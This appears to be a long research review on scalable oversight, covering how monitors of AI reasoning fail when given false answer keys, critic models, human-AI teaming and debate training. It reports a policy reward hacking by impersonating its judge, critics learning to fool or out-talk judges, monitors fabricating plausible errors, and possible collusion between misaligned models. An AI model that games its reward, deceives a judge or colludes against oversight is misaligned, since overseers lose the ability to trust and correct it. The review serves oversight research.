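faulty solutions flagged = 83 / (83 + 24) = 77.6%

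sound solutions passed = 130 / 130 = 100%

balanced accuracy = (77.6% + 100%) / 2 = 88.8%

The rule uses none of the reasoning and beats the average monitor by 9 points. In the notation used earlier, it is S(0, strong), with the answer key in place of the auxiliary model. It would miss all 24 faulty solutions with right answers, which a monitor can catch only by reading the reasoning.

The rule could have produced nearly all of the monitors' gains. When given the correct answer, the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. On the 24 with right answers, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. They also became less likely to flag sound solutions, because they took a match with the known answer as evidence that a solution was sound. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with right answers, the monitors'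 balanced accuracy rose just from 58.6% to 59.7%.

Giving monitors the correct answers also hid large differences in their capability. Without the answers, Claude Fable 5 beat Qwen3 32B by more than 30 points of balanced accuracy. With the answers, Qwen3 32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong final answers and Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Researchers who used only those solutions and supplied the answers might conclude that a much weaker monitor is nearly as good as the best one.

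For seven of the monitors, the researchers then kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt described as correct. When the prompt gave the solution's own wrong answer as correct, the share of faulty solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly without seeing an answer. It passed the solution in 2 of those cases after seeing the true answer and in 98 after seeing the false one.

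False answers also made the monitors report errors that weren't there. When the supplied answer contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning rather than the conclusion, so its explanation would look like careful checking to a reader.

More capable monitors were not safer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong final answers when it had no answer to compare them with, but only 19.2% when the prompt described the wrong answer as correct. This isn't necessarily a failure of judgement, because trusting an answer that the instructions call correct is reasonable. But when a monitor is given an answer, its score depends partly on whether that answer is correct.

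*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports almost the opposite problem. Judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they already believed, although they were instructed to grade against it. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge can more easily overrule a reference that it recognises as wrong. That study swapped the references artificially, which made some of them implausible, whereas the false answers in physics were either the solution's own conclusion or another model's mistake on the same question.

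Benchmarks can also contain false references by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected these before testing the monitors. If a study left such errors in, a policy that made the same mistake as the answer key would probably get past a monitor that relied on the key.

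The evidence on right answers with faulty reasoning is thin, because there were only 24 such solutions and most of their errors did little harm. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or was later repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument. One of them addressed whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. A monitor that misses a harmless slip isn't necessarily a bad safeguard, so the low detection rates on this group exaggerate the danger. The experiment with swapped answers is stronger evidence, because it didn't depend on these 24 solutions.

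A monitor that has to stop a model before it acts has even less information, because there is no conclusion yet for the monitor to check. Yeadon and colleagues imitated this by showing monitors one step at a time without the correct answer. Average balanced accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 63.7% when the monitors read the whole solution and 79.6% when they also knew the answer. The step-by-step figure is low partly because a single false alarm at any step counted against the whole solution. Even so, accuracy when the monitors know the answer is a poor guide to what they could do while a model is still working.

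## Critics that help people and stronger models

A critique, unlike a monitor's warning, is useful only if a person or another model can act on its details. If a person with a critic does no better than the critic alone, the critic's ability explains the whole gain. The best evidence against that explanation comes from critics that are no stronger than the models they criticise, although most of these critics learned from test results or answer keys.

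### People questioning a chatbot

In their 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues scored people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. The scores for people are averages over individual participants.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
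| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The pair beat the model's direct answers by about 18 points but its best answers by only about 10, so better prompting accounts for nearly half of the pair's apparent advantage. The participants did something similar by hand, asking for step-by-step reasoning and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would repeat its answer. On the reading questions, they asked for quotes and looked them up in the story.

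Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. This feedback seems to have helped little, since their accuracy barely rose from the first half of the work to the second. The pairs also made confident mistakes. On exam questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

### CriticGPT and its reviewers

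In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested a dedicated critic on more realistic work. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The team then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

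The researchers compared reviews by CriticGPT, by contractors alone, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments. The code contained real ChatGPT errors that an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did.

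Raters preferred the critic's reviews to those of unaided contractors 62.8% of the time, and preferred reviews by contractors working with the critic 60.4% of the time. The difference between these two rates is well within the margin of error. The rates are similar because the critic found the bugs and the contractors mostly removed some of its false reports, often deleting its comments but less often adding their own. The critic's ability therefore accounts for essentially all of the gain over unaided people in finding bugs, though contractors working with the critic raise fewer false alarms than the critic alone.

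CriticGPT's training improved its critiques without making the model larger. It started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT, yet raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. But the training data included people's knowledge of where the bugs were, and critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

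McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running either program, which of two competition programs passed its tests. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many programs to find convincing wrong ones but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

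### Dividing the work by confidence

A person can improve a stronger model's accuracy by judging only the cases where the model is unreliable. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence and measured the rater's confidence as the share of runs that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used a majority vote of human raters instead.

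| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The arithmetic is simple. People judged 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI:

gain = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

Here the combination beat the AI, its stronger member, so the AI's ability can't explain all of the result. The 1.6-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

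The last row adds another 2 points, but some of that gain may come from the raters' practice. Raters from the earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round, practised raters without any assistance brought the combination to 90.3%. By then, the AI's evidence no longer helped, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

The form of the help also mattered before the raters had much practice. On the uncertain sentences, unaided individuals were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Showing people only search results and quotes from web pages raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86% but significantly lowered the second, because people had started to copy the AI's mistakes.

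A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same copying but no reliable benefit from combining human and AI judgements. It covered 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

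That ceiling overstates what is achievable because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, a person who guesses is right half the time when the model is wrong, but nobody could know in advance when to trust the guess. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the person and the model. Even when they picked the best rule for each setting after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

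This result may differ from DeepMind's because the AI's confidence score was less informative here. In the DeepMind study, the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well on a single task. Across the varied items here, Claude Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 73% of the time.

Showing people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet barely changed their overall accuracy (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead helped by splitting the task into parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but there was a similar drop on the items that Gemini got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't reveal that people corrected fewer of the models' errors, and those corrections are what make human oversight useful. The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and on two of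 the eight datasets the assistants lacked the web search that the models had when they answered alone, which may have made their help worse.

### Models that correct themselves

In self-correction, a model criticises and then revises its own answer without help from a stronger model. McAleese and colleagues write that such methods have succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information during the correction. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, which reported that self-correction without outside feedback could make answers worse.

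Correct labels can produce a gain without any useful criticism. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. If someone checks the answer key and lets the model try once more only when its first answer is wrong, its chance of success rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%. Without the key, the model has to decide when to revise, and it may change right answers to wrong ones.

Xie and colleagues measured both effects on difficult competition programming problems. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder, is an open model with 32 billion parameters. It revised each program once after receiving a critique. Its final score is its original score plus the share of programs it fixed, minus the share it broke.

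| Source of the critique | Fixed | Broken | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Policy itself | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Policy itself, shown test results | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| Trained critic | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Self-criticism gained 3.88 points when the policy could see test results, but only 0.48 when it couldn't. More rounds didn't help much either. After five rounds of criticising its own programs, GPT-4o scored 20.61%, the same score it started with.

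Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found the same on competition mathematics. Self-criticism raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 14.4% to 14.5% on one year's problems and did not change it on another year's. A model of the same size trained to reason at length gained 1 to 3 points, so self-correction without outside help sometimes helps.

### A trained critic that beat GPT-4o

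The last row of the programming table is strong evidence that a better critic need not be a more capable model. Xie and colleagues made this critic from the same Qwen model that wrote the programs. GPT-4o was much better at writing programs, scoring 20.61% to Qwen's 7.88%, but its critiques were less useful than this critic's.

The training had two stages. The researchers first ran programs on their tests and gave the model hints based on the results, such as an input that had produced the wrong output. The model wrote critiques with these hints, then learned through supervised fine-tuning to write similar critiques without them. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of each program, and the policy revised the program after reading each one. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning made a critique more likely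 if its reward was above the average for that program:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of eight critiques lead to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques each have an advantage of 1.7, and the others each have −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

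The trained critic led GPT-4o only because it broke fewer correct programs; it fixed slightly fewer faulty ones. It had apparently learned when to leave a program unchanged. After five rounds, its lead grew to nearly 4 points (16.24% versus 12.48%).

The trained critic also helped a stronger policy. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, one round with the critic raised its score from 20.61% to 23.03%, and five rounds raised it to 25.45%. The advantage depends on the benchmark, though. On LiveCodeBench, the same critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 33.39%, while the untrained Qwen model raised it to 35.36%. Averaged over three benchmarks, GPT-4o scored only 0.35 points higher after one critique from the trained critic than after one of its own.

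A second attempt alone could explain part of the gain over no critique, but not the lead over GPT-4o's critiques, because the policy revised its programs with either critic. The researchers never tested a second attempt without a critique, and they generated revisions without the random sampling used for the first drafts, which may itself have improved the code. But the policy also got a second attempt when it critiqued its own programs, and it gained only 0.48 points.

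Training gave the critic new information from the tests for 18,820 problems, although it saw no test results when it reviewed new programs. The training might also have made it better at programming. The results don't include the trained critic's score when it writes the programs itself. If that score were well above 7.88%, the critic would no longer be a weak model helping an equally weak one. Another useful comparison would be to train the policy directly on the same problems and tests.

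### Good verdicts and good advice

Tang and colleagues come closer to showing what such a critic learns. They first trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on critiques written by a larger reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The second applied when the critic correctly rejected an answer, and was proportional to the share of revised answers that were correct.

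| Critic | Policy's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% |
| After imitating the larger model's critiques | 15.0% |
| After further training on verdicts only | 19.6% |
| After further training on verdicts, then on both rewards | 21.2% |

The second row gives some evidence about plain retries. Its critic correctly judged 80.6% of answers, but about 86% of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored higher. Still, to reach 80.6%, the critic must have rejected at least three quarters of the wrong answers. The policy then revised the rejected answers, and its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Telling the policy that an answer was wrong and giving it vague advice evidently wasn't enough, although some of the revisions may have spoiled correct answers.

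Rewarding only verdicts produced most of the later improvement, and rewarding successful revisions added 1.6 points. During this training, the average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The critic may have learned to judge answers by working through the problem again, which would also give the policy better advice. Like the critic in the programming study, it learned from problems with known answers. Tang and colleagues don't report how well it would have solved the test problems itself.

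A trained critic of the same size, built on the reasoning model, also filtered answers from larger models. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated 32 answers per problem, and the critic discarded those it classified as wrong before a majority vote. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than with an unfiltered vote, or less than half a problem on average on a test of 30 problems.

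### Weak critics of strong models

A critic that is clearly weaker than the policy provides a cleaner test. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used small models to criticise larger ones, without training either. On competition mathematics, the critic solved 40.0% of the problems by itself, and the policy solved 71.7%. The table shows the policy's score with one answer and the share of questions on which at least one of 16 answers was right.

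| | Science questions | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no critic | 50.5% | 61.6% | 71.7% |
| One answer, revised after a weak critique | 52.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Any of 16, no critic | 83.8% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Any of 16, revised after weak critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% | 90.0% |

These gains can't come from a stronger auxiliary model. The mathematics result is fragile, since 3.3 points on 60 problems is a difference of two problems. The instruction-following gain is much larger.

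However, the comparison is unequal because the policy writes each answer once without a critic and twice with one. Extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gain on instructions, where the policy got at least one of two independent answers right 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a single revised answer. On science questions, eight revised answers also did better than 16 unrevised ones, but on mathematics they did slightly worse.

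Jin and colleagues didn't test the more obvious alternative of asking the policy to reread its answer and improve it. That might work well for instructions such as a word limit, because the policy can check its own draft against the request.

Another of their conditions comes close to testing uninformative criticism. They looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it for all 16 answers to the same question. On science questions, the score was 83.3% and the whole gain disappeared. On instructions, the score was 88.0% and about four fifths of the gain remained. This suggests that the critique's content mattered for science, while most of the benefit for instructions came from the chance to revise.

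The evidence for this contrast is rough because some questions had no harmful critique to reuse and the scores are noisy. With one answer per question, there was only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions were effectively the same, yet their scores on instructions ranged from 68.3% to 73.8%.

### Learning from a weak critique

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already read the critique. The model writes an answer y to a question x, and the weak critic writes a critique f. A frozen copy of the model sees the critique and acts as the teacher, while the copy being trained does not see it. At each token of the answer, training reduces the difference between their predictions for the next token:

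loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_frozen(· | x, f, y_<t))

Here y_<t is the answer so far, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the model without the critique gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The KL is zero when the critique doesn't change the prediction. After each round, the improved model writes new answers for the critic.

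On instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak score is also biased upward because the researchers identified the peak using the same 121 questions on which they reported the score.

The strong model is its own teacher, so the method doesn't copy a more capable one. But the filtering relies on correct labels, because the researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the answer revised after reading it was correct. This weakens their case that the method suits tasks that lack reliable labels. It also means some of the gain may come from selecting questions the model can already answer.

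The only baseline was the model before training. A closer comparison would keep the same filter and training procedure but replace every critique with a fixed request to check the answer. If accuracy on instructions still rose by about 7 points, the weak critic would have contributed little.

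## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The weak-critic experiments ruled out a stronger auxiliary model as the explanation by making the critic smaller than the policy. A Google DeepMind experiment ruled it out by having one model play both roles. Unlike the debate experiments described so far, it also trained the policy and the critic against each other.

### A critic with the policy's own weights

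Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. In debate, the same model also writes a critique, which the judge reads before voting. If a share r of the votes goes to the policy, then:

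policy's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

Six votes out of eight give the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The answer key served only to measure accuracy.

In the baseline, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so debate closed this share of the gap:

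(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

No model stronger than the policy was used, so a stronger helper can't explain the two points. Preliminary runs with frozen outside critics did no better than the baseline, which suggests the critic has to learn alongside the policy.

However, the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, which alone could delay reward hacking. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because the critic otherwise learned to win by being long-winded. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to fool the judge.

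### The cases side by side

In this table, "not run" means the study did not make that comparison. The studies used different tests, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared across rows.

| Method and study | Auxiliary model | Held fixed | Reported gain | What remained in the fairest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback training, Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 as feedback model | Prompts, base model | Often over 10 points of win rate | Nothing over imitating GPT-4's answers |
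| Preference training on small models' answers, Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o as feedback model | Prompts, answers, starting policy | 5.7 points | 6.2 points with a rule in place of GPT-4o |
| Constitutional training, Bai and colleagues | Feedback model from the policy's own series | Model series | More harmless than training on human labels | Not run: same feedback model, no constitution |
| Debate over a hidden story, Khan and colleagues | Debaters that can read the story | Judge | 28 points over the unaided judge | 17 points below a model that reads the story |
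| Debate on nine question sets, Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater | Judge, debater | Better than consultancy on every set | No overall lead over open consultancy |
| Proposer–critic debate, larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues | 122-billion-parameter critic | Solutions, speeches | 14.0 points of macro-F1 over consultancy | 1.9 to 3.3 points with the critic's model as judge |
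| Choosing answers by debate, Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as critic | Solutions, judge | Better than extra thinking on two of three question sets | Not run: Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
| Disagreement resolution, Jiang and colleagues | Two stronger experts | Experts, judge | 12.9 points over debate | 2.5 points below the better expert |
| Reading a model's reasoning, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang | Qwen3.8-27B as monitor | Monitor | 36 points over reading the response | All 36 points |
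| Giving monitors the answer, Yeadon and colleagues | An answer key, not a model | Monitors, solutions | 16 points of balanced accuracy | 9 points below simply comparing final answers |
| Critiques for human reviewers, McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT | Code under review | Preferred to unaided reviews 60.4% of the time | Nothing over CriticGPT alone, except fewer false reports |
| Trained critic, Xie and colleagues | Critic made from the policy's own model | Policy | 3.9 points over no critique | 3.4 points over self-criticism; not run: training the policy on the same tests |
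| Debate during training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | The policy itself as critic | Judge, starting policy | 2.1 points of peak accuracy | Not run: a policy-sized model as judge |

When the auxiliary model could do the task alone, the method usually added little to what that model achieved. Gains held up better when the auxiliary model was weak, was built from the policy itself, or was the same in both conditions.

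As the OpenTrust example shows, a method with a negative result in the last column could still be the better safeguard against a model that lies.

### How a model's ability reaches the result

The most direct route is imitation, where the policy learns from text the stronger model wrote. AI feedback training with a weak teacher is an example, and the evidence is good because Sharma and colleagues tested it directly by having GPT-4 write the example answers. Imitation doesn't explain the results of Geng and colleagues, because their policy became better than the small model whose answers it learned to prefer.

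A judge can also defer to a stronger model's verdict. The best evidence comes from the physics monitors, because Yeadon and colleagues changed only the answer in the prompt and the monitors' verdicts changed with it. In disagreement resolution, the judge adopted 605 of 607 consensus answers, which is weaker evidence of deference.

The evidence for deference is weaker in proposer–critic debate, though one result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests it. Reading the critic's opening made the larger Qwen judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong program and barely changed how often it accepted right ones. The Opus judge had been too strict, and the critic made it 33 points more likely to accept a right solution, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Careful checking could explain most of these changes, but the increase in wrong solutions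 accepted looks more like deference, because the critic's own errors were mostly of that kind.

CriticGPT's human reviewers deferred only in part, since they removed some of its false reports.

A third possibility is that the stronger model evaluates the same evidence more accurately. The eight physics monitors differed widely in accuracy when given the same solutions without the answers. Constitutional labelling probably belongs here too, because using a larger labeller improved agreement with people far more than longer instructions did. But that evidence comes from summaries, not from training on a full constitution.

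In debate over a story hidden from the judge, the judge seems to have gained mainly by seeing quotes from it, so this case doesn't quite fit any of these descriptions.

Finally, a result can look better because the evaluator is the same model as the teacher or feedback model. This may have inflated the scores in the 2024 study of AI feedback, where GPT-4 filled all three roles. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that a similar model is enough to cause the problem. They measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

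similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with two options, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

The researchers then had nine judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

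This bias can't affect final scores that come from hidden tests or an answer key, as they do in proposer–critic debate on code and the DeepMind training experiment.

### Three findings that look alike

A large gain from a method with a strong auxiliary model is compatible with three quite different findings. The gain may disappear when the auxiliary model is held fixed:

S(1, strong) ≤ S(0, strong)

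AI feedback training in the 2024 study is the clearest case.

Or the gain may need both a capable auxiliary model and the method:

S(1, strong) > S(0, strong), but S(1, weak) ≈ S(0, none)

Proposer–critic debate on code fits this description. The critic's opening still helped when one Qwen model filled every role, so the method contributed something. But the opening made no significant difference in the two pairs whose critics were no better than the judge. The researchers did not test the same judge with both a strong and a weak critic, so this contrast is between different pairs of models. In the DeepMind training experiment, frozen outside critics failed, so the training mattered. But nobody tried training a weaker critic, so the experiment does not show whether the critic's strength mattered too.

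The gain may also hold across auxiliary models:

S(1, weak) ≈ S(1, strong) > S(0, none)

Geng and colleagues showed this when they replaced GPT-4o's preferences with a rule about model size. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a similar result with a principle as broad as "best for humanity". The feedback model first writes its own answer, then uses it as a reference for criticising the candidates. Feedback from Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters improved the policies trained on it in both cases.

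Preference training with AI feedback therefore appears under both the first finding and the last. Each finding applies to a particular starting policy, set of answers and set of tests, and doesn't establish how well the method works in general.

### Is dependence on a strong helper a defect?

Sceptics argue that a gain which depends on a stronger helper is no evidence about how to supervise systems stronger than any helper. Once the policy is the most capable model available, the only equally capable helper will be a copy of it, which is no more trustworthy than the original. Julian Michael's objection that Elasky and colleagues' protocol isn't adversarial tends to support the same conclusion.

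This argument has to assume that the strong model, and any copy of it, may be dishonest. If people knew that the strongest model was honest, they could simply ask it.

Defenders reply that an oversight protocol is meant to transfer a strong model's ability to a weak judge. Michael also accepts part of this argument. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he welcomed the hidden-story result that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. If better debaters didn't help the judge, the protocol would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

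Part of the disagreement between the two sides arises because "stronger" can mean stronger than the policy or stronger than the judge. GPT-4 was stronger than the policies it helped to train, but developers training a frontier model have no stronger model to use. The critics in proposer–critic debate and in the DeepMind experiment were stronger than the judge but only as strong as the policy. Developers can always run a second copy of the policy as this kind of critic.

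*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) provides early evidence that such a critic can be useful. Critiques from a model helped people evaluate summaries, although the task was already not hard for people. The trend across model sizes suggested that larger models might become better at helping people evaluate the models' own outputs.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect developers who use debate training to have current models judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that a policy optimised strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. If they are right, a stronger judge would not fully replace a critic that learns along with the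 policy.

A critic of equal strength may miss what the policy misses. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a strong model learns more from a weaker supervisor when the two differ more in what they get right. The second finding weakens the sceptics' case a little, because a model that is weaker overall can still get some things right that the policy gets wrong.

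Defenders don't need to assume that the policy's answers are honest, or even that the critic is. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But defenders do need both sides to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, so they plan to start with models that don't collude and reward them for opposing each other.

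Cooperative protocols depend more on honesty than debate does. Jiang and colleagues assume that their experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that debate is just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. That claim seems too strong if only one participant is dishonest. In a zero-sum debate, the honest one still gains by exposing the lie, whereas in disagreement resolution it may be talked into agreeing.

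Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came closest to testing collusion. They told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to persuade the judge of the wrong verdict, which meant defending the policy's errors. They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. After training, the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with the weakened judge, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable. The policy had learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem earned more reward. Training can remove the effect of a prompted instruction more easily than a goal the model already has, and the researchers left testing a model with such a goal to future work.

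## Controls that separate the method from the auxiliary model

Many of the comparisons missing from earlier studies would have needed only one or two more conditions. Seven controls cover most cases. Each rules out a particular explanation for a gain, so a study usually needs several.

### Leaving out the method

In the auxiliary-alone baseline, the auxiliary model does the task directly. Comparing its accuracy with the method's shows whether the method adds anything. The baseline takes little compute, usually one call per item, while the method takes several.

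A single-model baseline is also easy to get wrong, because its score depends on the prompt. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and usually vote. Most versions have no judge and don't assign sides. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% with the original version of debate. That was about 9 points above its score when it received only the question (65.3%), but 6 points below its score when the prompt also told it to think step by step (80.7%). None of the five debate methods tested beat step-by-step prompting in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

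If the auxiliary model produces training data or advice, a closer control keeps that role and removes only the method. For example, a feedback model labels the same pairs of answers without the constitution, or a judge reads the strong model's answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the parts of a debate in this way, adding the proposer's answer, the critic's opening and the later speeches one at a time, so that a jump in the score can be traced to one of them.

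In a training study, this control requires another full training run. It can also understate a method's effect, for example when the feedback model already applies a constitution's principles without being prompted to.

### Changing the auxiliary model

Researchers can also keep the method but replace the strong auxiliary model with one that is no better than the judge. A second copy of the judge is the simplest choice and is inexpensive. If the gain remains, the auxiliary model's superior ability can't explain it. This is why Jin and colleagues' results with weak critics are such useful evidence.

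If the gain remains with a weak auxiliary model, it may still come from the extra text or the second look at the problem rather than from the method. If the gain disappears, the method may be worthless, or it may need a capable auxiliary model to work. Researchers also have to check that the weak model is weak at this task, because a larger model isn't always better at it. The gpt-oss critic, for example, was larger than its judge but worse at checking programs.

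Repeating the experiment with five or six auxiliary models shows whether the gain rises steadily with the auxiliary model's ability, levels off, or depends on one particular model. Each additional model has to be tested both with and without the method.

The results depend on which role the researchers vary. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had critic models comment on pieces of writing and another model revise them. An AI evaluator rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revised texts hardly improved. With the critiques held fixed, larger revisers produced much better revisions. Varying only the critic's size would have suggested that model size barely matters in this method.

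Models from different developers also differ in style and training data, so a sweep across them changes more than ability. Using a single model with different thinking budgets can reduce this problem. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested models at different thinking settings on 820 problems. Several model families gained 0.6 to 0.9 logits between their lowest and highest settings, which is similar to or larger than the gap between neighbouring frontier families. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and a gain of 0.7 would raise a 50% score to 67%. But a model that thinks for longer also uses more compute, which needs its own control.

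### Matching the compute

If a method calls a model nine times per question, the baseline should get nine calls as well. Researchers usually use them to ask the same question nine times and take a majority vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with multi-agent debate among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did the same with 23 small open models, matching three debaters over three rounds with nine independent answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten calls per item on a task of inferring attributes that were only implied. The table shows average accuracy. For Choi and colleagues, the debate column gives the best of nine debate versions.

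| Study and model | One answer | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
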